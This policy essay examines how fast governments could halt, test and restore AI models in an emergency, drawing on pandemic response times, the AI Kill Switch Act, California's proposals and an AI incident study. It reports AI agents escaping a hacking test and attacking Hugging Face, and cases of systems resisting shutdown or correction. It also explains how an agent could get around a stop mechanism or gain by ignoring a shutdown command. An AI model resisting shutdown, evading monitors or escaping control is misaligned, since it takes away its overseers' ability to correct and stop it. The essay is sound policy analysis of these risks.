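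It would probably be wrong to conclude from this that writing a plan helps more than rehearsing it. The difference between the two figures is small, neither accounts for income, and the index uses only public information, so unpublished exercises don't count. The general effectiveness of a country's government had a much stronger correlation, at −0.60.

Individual cases support rehearsal more clearly. Congress's 2006 order for a health data network and the CDC's coronavirus laboratory both looked like preparation but proved inadequate when they were needed.

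People can also rehearse for the wrong event. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Repeating the influenza exercise would not necessarily have exposed that mistake, since it would have started from the same assumption.

For AI, a useful drill would time the whole task. A company could receive a mock order, take a model offline, confirm that every copy under its control had stopped, and go through the steps for restoring it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when staff needed it in September 2026, and a realistic drill might have exposed the fault beforehand. Government evaluators could practise reaching a verdict on an unfamiliar model in three days. If they failed, they would at least learn which input had delayed them.

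### Choosing what to prepare

No government can prepare for everything. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose without first predicting which crisis is most likely.

They begin with a varied set of scenarios. Their pilot covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind they pick three features with two options each. In a cyber crisis, for example, the harm may or may not be intended, access to the AI may be concentrated or widespread, and the system may or may not act without human approval. That gives eight combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one. This should prevent a lopsided list. An earlier American exercise used 15 national planning scenarios, of which 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted towards terrorism.

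The team then lists what a government might need to do, as the pairs of functions and targets described earlier, and checks each capability against each scenario. Three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates, come before any scores:

- Applicable: does this scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

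Raters also give the capability two scores from 1 to 3, one for how much it would help and one for how much it would harm others. Suppose criminals are using a public model to attack hospitals, and a rater considers the capability to contain the model's deployment. The capability is applicable, but the rater might judge it not deployable if no law clearly allows a halt, and not necessary if hospitals could repair the flaws in time. The rater might give it 3 for effectiveness and, because legitimate users would lose access, 2 for harm.

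A government can then apply whatever rule suits its priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under a rule that accepts anything that helps at least partly without severe side effects. Under a rule that counts only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios and containing a deployment in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while a halt is needed less often but can be decisive.

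The pilot also measured how often a scenario required a capability that a government could not use in time without preparing beforehand. This was true of 62% of the pairings for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises, where existing institutions could do part of the work.

These figures come from assessments by only four members of the team, who rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. With 28 scenarios, that covers at most 364 of the 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario. The ranking is plausible, but four other raters could easily have produced different percentages.

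A yes-or-no gate also doesn't show how late a government would be, so planners would still have to estimate the wait for each missing input. Some missing inputs are easy to put in place. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking in advance which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work.

### What current measures would supply

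Lawmakers have concentrated on authority and data. The table compares two American proposals with a reporting law already in force.

| Measure | Input supplied | Trigger | Time limits | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Authority, a technical means to stop | A "covered incident" has occurred | Rules within 90 days of enactment, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Bill in Congress |
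| California's recommendations | Standards, independent testing, authority | An emergency, still to be defined in law | Still to be set | Still to be set | Proposal |
| California's SB 53 | Data | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Civil penalties | In force since January 2026 |

Members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) within three days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. They could move quickly because they already had a draft, dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a covered incident.

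Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. Loss of control also counts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help the later investigation. The government would verify that the shutdown had happened.

The bill would fit the events of 2026 poorly. In June, nobody had reported harm from Fable 5, so the bill probably would not have allowed that halt, because its power requires an incident to have occurred. In July, the agents escaped while taking a hacking test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Officials could argue that an attack on another company is no longer a test, but they might have to win that argument during an emergency.

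The bill's size limits create another gap. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, which adapts someone else's model, could easily fall below the revenue limit.

The fines would also hurt smaller companies far more than larger ones. A daily fine of $20 million is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion. A rich company that believed the order was wrong could afford to resist for a while, and the department could fine it only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

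If a company obeys, the bill would save little time on the shutdown, which took less than five hours in June. Its main benefit would be a clearer legal basis and a tested way to stop. It would do little to speed up the slower decision about when a model is safe enough to return.

California's proposals address that problem more directly. The recommendations of 18 November 2026 would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If testers already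 knew a model and the standard it had to meet, they could probably check a repair much faster than agencies did in June.

California law already sets out a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and provides for a register of AI auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom has told agencies to speed up both. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, so its orders could reach many developers directly. But the shutdown power still needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The testing organisations will remain mostly a plan until they have staff and methods.

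Incident reporting laws give governments data, although often too slowly for an emergency. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report to the state's emergency services office, but its 24-hour rule for imminent danger is much more useful. Mengesha and colleagues say a comparable EU duty starts on 2 August 2026 and New York's in January 2027. A deadline doesn't help until a company recognises that it has an incident, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed. The recipient also has to be able to use the report, and these laws generally specify what companies must send but not how the state will verify or act on it.

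China has included AI in its national emergency system, which addresses a different gap, the lack of a responsible body. If officials already know who leads, they can skip an argument that might otherwise take up the first days of a crisis. A designated lead might also have shortened the approvals that followed the June halt. But a lead agency without tests, staff or access to the models could end up like the CDC, which had the job without the means to do it.

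### The case against a standing power to halt AI

Kevin Frazier objects to an AI kill switch on the grounds that it is unclear who could shut off what and when. That objection only partly applies to the House of Representatives bill. Under the bill, the homeland security secretary would decide, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

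The bill is much less clear about when the secretary could act. Ten deaths is a precise threshold, but the bill also covers a model that conceals an "intention" or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Neither of these requires a minimum level of harm, so a minor malfunction could arguably qualify. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which limits the damage from vague triggers but leaves a lot to one official's judgement. California's power could be broader still, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes it as covering systems that state officials deem dangerous.

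A standing power can also change behaviour without anybody using it, as the June order may have done when officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials with a clearer shutdown power could make such requests more forcefully, including for political reasons, and a court can't easily review an order that nobody has issued. But this risk would remain without the new power, because officials may stretch an old law instead, as they did in June.

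Narrowing the triggers is one way to answer these objections, but it makes acting early harder. A compromise would allow mild measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling a single capability, when there is evidence of a credible risk, and allow a full shutdown only when there is an incident. The bill asks the secretary to consider a graduated system like this when deciding what companies must be able to do, but it still allows emergency orders only when there is an incident.

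Preparing substitutes would also help. The bill mentions moving services that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. Having these ready would reduce the harm from a false alarm and make an early halt easier to justify. In the earlier example, where waiting would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, halving the harm from a false alarm lowers the threshold for acting from 10% to about 5%.

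The bill sets no expiry date for an order, which is a serious omission given that the Title 42 order outlived its public health purpose. An order could instead lapse after 14 days unless the secretary renewed it with written reasons. That alone would not have ended the 18-day halt in June, but officials would have had to justify the last four days in writing. A dangerous model might return because of a missed deadline, but renewing an order takes far less work than writing one.

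Court review is the weakest of the safeguards in a short emergency. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that court's decision, so a short halt could end before the court rules.

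## How far can a pandemic predict an AI crisis?

Predicting the response to an AI crisis from the speed of the pandemic response assumes that governments would react to dangerous software much as they reacted to a virus. Others who have compared the pandemic with an AI crisis have mostly asked whether institutions heed warnings or learn from disasters, not how long particular tasks take.

### What earlier comparisons inferred

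In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to question the hope that a slow takeoff would give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative, and it is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

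Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic offered the same three advantages and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had experience with epidemics such as SARS but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

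In a later comment on the essay, Krakovna added that Britain had hesitated to lock down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. But governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, suggesting that institutions improve with practice, at least against familiar threats. South Korea's testing programme and the Federal Reserve support the same conclusion, and the dates of their responses are better established.

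Several readers who replied to Krakovna doubted the analogy. One argued that the pandemic created unfamiliar problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, whereas the causes of dangerous AI behaviour should appear first in weaker systems that people can study. Others answered that governments had also failed at problems experts had described for years, and the first reader accepted this. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that early signs are not enough. Its staff saw some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but missed its significance.

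The same reader noted that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That is far too slow for a virus whose cases double every few days, but fast for a problem that grows over years. Developers can also decline to release a dangerous model, while nobody can fully prevent new viruses.

Another reader thought the pandemic looked more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus went from unknown to everywhere in weeks. Krakovna partly agreed, treating the response in 2020 as the better guide to an AI crisis that develops over months, and the state of preparations before 2020 as the better guide to a slow one.

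Almost all the pandemic delivery times describe the response, so they should apply best to an AI crisis that lasts weeks or months, that people can at least partly see, and that governments can do something about.

*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, gives a more favorable account of the American record and presents pandemic preparedness as an instructive model for dealing with AI threats. The plans may be instructive, but that view is hard to reconcile with the CDC's faulty early test kits.

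*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, examines which crises lead to lasting international rules by comparing COVID-19 with the 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack. The financial crisis led to new rules for banks. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, every major economy was losing money at once, and officials understood how the panic spread. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and governments argued about where the virus came from.

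Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis-driven governance works best when it uses existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. This resembles the explanation for the speed of pandemic responses but supports it only weakly, because the team chose its three cases for variety and a crisis can produce lasting rules without quick action.

WannaCry is probably the closest of the three to an AI emergency. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service. Private companies and a recently created government cybersecurity centre led the first response. By the evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Similarly, England had the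 power to restrict gatherings in February 2020 but did not use it that month.

### Four differences between the two kinds of crisis

An AI crisis could unfold in hours, and officials would not necessarily act any faster. A halt that is very fast by pandemic standards could therefore be too slow. If COVID-19 infections doubled every four days, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in the three days between England's lockdown announcement and the lockdown becoming law. If WannaCry started on one computer and grew steadily, it needed to double about every 80 minutes to reach 200,000 computers within a day. At that rate, it would have grown about elevenfold during a delay of 4 hours and 38 minutes, as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A decision that took a day would have come after most of the attack.

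In a crisis like that, somebody has to decide beforehand or leave the decision to whoever runs the machines. Another option is to slow the damage. Perez suggests that the law could require a wait between an AI agent's instruction and an irreversible result, such as by holding a bank transfer before it settles. This would give people time to intervene but would also delay legitimate transfers.

The second difference is that a few companies control the AI systems. A lockdown needs millions of people to comply, while a halt may need only one company, which shortens delivery. Concentrated control probably lengthens evaluations and some decisions, because the companies also hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail. In 2020, health officials could count patients without asking a technology company, although the British tracing app depended on a tool that Apple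 and Google controlled. Concentrated control also makes a single refusal more serious. A stay-at-home order keeps most of its benefit if 5% of people ignore it, but a halt may have no benefit if the only company able to stop a model refuses.

An AI system may also resist attempts to stop it. Perez notes that a capable AI agent could model the mechanism meant to stop it and find a way around it, whereas a train resists only through its momentum. A virus can evolve, but it can't work out what health officials are planning and act to prevent it.

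Designers can't reliably make an agent obey a shutdown command by penalising disobedience. If the agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command but earns 1,001 for finishing its task, it still gains by ignoring the command. A larger penalty only means that the task must be worth more before the agent gains by disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues, whose proof Perez summarises, showed that the designer has to rank the stop command above every other goal.

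Resistance lengthens delivery. If each attempt to stop a system takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, the average time to stop it is t/p. If each attempt takes five hours and works one time in four, stopping the system would take 20 hours on average, and longer if it learns from each failure. Resistance has been rare so far. Perez counted two cases among 1,213 incidents: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022 and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. That count stops in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

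Users may also resist a halt. Many people opposed lockdowns, but hardly anyone wanted to keep the virus itself, whereas many would want to keep a useful AI system and some would have businesses that depend on it. They might sue, lobby officials or run copies of an open-weight model, which could delay the halt or make it incomplete.

Finally, people may dispute the signs of danger for longer in an AI crisis. Even the pandemic's death toll was open to some dispute. The official worldwide total is more than 7 million, while the estimates of excess deaths that Wilkinson and colleagues cite run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But full hospitals made the danger hard to deny. A dangerous AI system might not harm anyone until very late. Krakovna expected people to dismiss each advance as not real AI, so that anyone who urged early action would look panicked.

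Ambiguous evidence may make decision times more variable instead of uniformly longer, because officials can act on very little evidence if they distrust a company and explain away a lot if they trust it. In June 2026, officials acted within about a day on evidence that Anthropic disputed. Disagreement is more likely to delay lifting a halt than imposing one, because lifting it requires both sides to accept that the system is safe.

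### Evidence from recorded AI incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents provides a check that does not depend on the pandemic. It uses reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the categories, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400. They first removed 187 incidents in which they judged that AI was not central to the harm. For the rest, they recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether anything could have.

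Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, and the mall did not decide to withdraw its robots until days later. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

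The 972 failures divide into three groups:

- In 340 cases (35%), somebody could have stopped the system but did not.
- In 506 cases (52%), the means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require their use.
- In 126 cases (13%), the technology to stop the system did not exist.

The first group resembles England's delay in February 2020. The other two lacked an input. Authority was missing much more often than in the pandemic examples, where governments usually had it or soon obtained it. A halt that requires a new law could therefore take months, even if the company could carry it out in minutes.

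The missing input also depended on the kind of incident:

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only produces output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
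| Agent that acts with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row shows why the June order may not generalise. Anthropic could switch off the model because it ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If nobody has a working way to stop an autonomous agent, halting it is a new-capacity task, and a clear legal power would not make that quick.

However, that row covers only 35 incidents, and most of the agents were physical machines. Of the 30 agents that nobody had the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software. People stopped agents in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only produce output, so agents were not generally harder to stop. In more than half of the cases where nobody stopped an agent, somebody could have. When an input was missing, it was usually technology.

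The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For feasibility, kappa was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies that the models would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance, so their 60% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Perez also reviewed 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, and changed five.

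A rule about fake videos and other AI-generated content makes the legal finding less secure. Perez had the models classify harms from such content as cases of missing legal authority whenever it spread through online platforms. Many of these cases could reasonably count as technical instead, because platforms can't reliably detect the content in advance. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to about 41%, and the overall result would reverse. The contrast between physical and other harms would probably survive but weaken.

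The database also contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a quiet, successful stop. Most of its incidents are nothing like an emergency. Above all, Perez recorded whether a stop happened but not how long it took. The study therefore supports sorting tasks by their missing inputs, but it can't confirm that one group takes days and the other takes months.

### How much one pandemic can show

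The pandemic offers few independent cases. The same officials ran the Federal Reserve's 13 lending schemes under the same legal clause in the same year, so a single unusual circumstance, such as the panic in March 2020, could have affected several of them at once.

A more serious weakness is that the categories were chosen after the results were known. Anyone who already knows that the stay-at-home orders were quick and the tracing app was slow can look for a feature that separates them. Suppose a researcher sorts eight tasks into four that should be fast and four that should be slow, and the first group contains exactly the four fastest. A random division would do this only once in 70 times. But if the researcher had tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing the tasks, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is 1 − (69/70)²⁰, or about 25%. The number 20 is only illustrative, but difficulty,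 scale, urgency and political will were all available as alternatives.

Perez reduced this problem by fixing the main categories before the models classified the 1,400 incidents, and by publicly registering four expectations before resolving the models' disagreements. None of the four covered the breakdown by harm and autonomy, so the finding about agents has the same weakness as the pandemic categories. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, who used Claude for parts of their work, can't settle the question either, because it relies on judgements about imagined crises.

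Most of the pandemic evidence also comes from rich countries, chiefly the United States, Britain and South Korea. Other studies share this limitation. Researchers at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government drew lessons for any future crisis from five wealthy countries: Britain, Italy, Germany, Singapore and Australia (Medical Xpress, 2023).

China would be a useful comparison because it might halt a domestic AI model quickly but be slow to evaluate it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the country has had a unified emergency framework since the early 2000s, with clear responsibilities and the ability to mobilise resources quickly, but most of the technical work of applying it to AI had yet to be done. Chinese rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

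Most countries have no frontier developer they can give orders to, so they would have to ask the US government, the Chinese government or the company itself to stop a model everywhere. Countries that had to wait for others to make and sell them vaccines during the pandemic are only a partial parallel.

The only evidence that an order can halt AI activity quickly is the June case, in which one government gave an order and the company obeyed within hours. The outcome could be very different with a less cooperative company.

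### What would count against the prediction

The idea that ready inputs lead to fast delivery is about what happens after a decision, so a slow decision, like England's before its first lockdown, would not refute it. Slow delivery when nothing was missing would count against it. South Korea could provide such a case, because its law already lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency shutdown of an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people. If a Korean company accepted a request, had a tested way to comply and still took three weeks, the prediction would clearly have failed. A single failure might be an accident, so refuting the idea would take several, in different countries.

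The comparison seems more likely to fail in the opposite way, with a government building something new within days because AI did most of the work. Hugging Face's agents analysed the traces of an attack within hours, and AI can now write much of the software that held up projects in 2020. If governments repeatedly created working tests or customer registers within a week, the gap in speed between using existing powers and building new capacity would mostly disappear for software and data. It might remain for laws, security clearances and agreement on what is safe, which have to wait for people to decide.

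A third possibility is that the difficulty of each task explains the response speeds better than preparation does. Timed exercises could test this before a crisis. A regulator could choose half of a dozen similar companies at random to rehearse a shutdown, then send all twelve the same mock shutdown order. If both groups took equally long, rehearsal would have saved no time on that task.

These tests would be fair only if, before anyone issued the order, forecasters published their list of inputs, the waits they expected and the date from which they would start counting.
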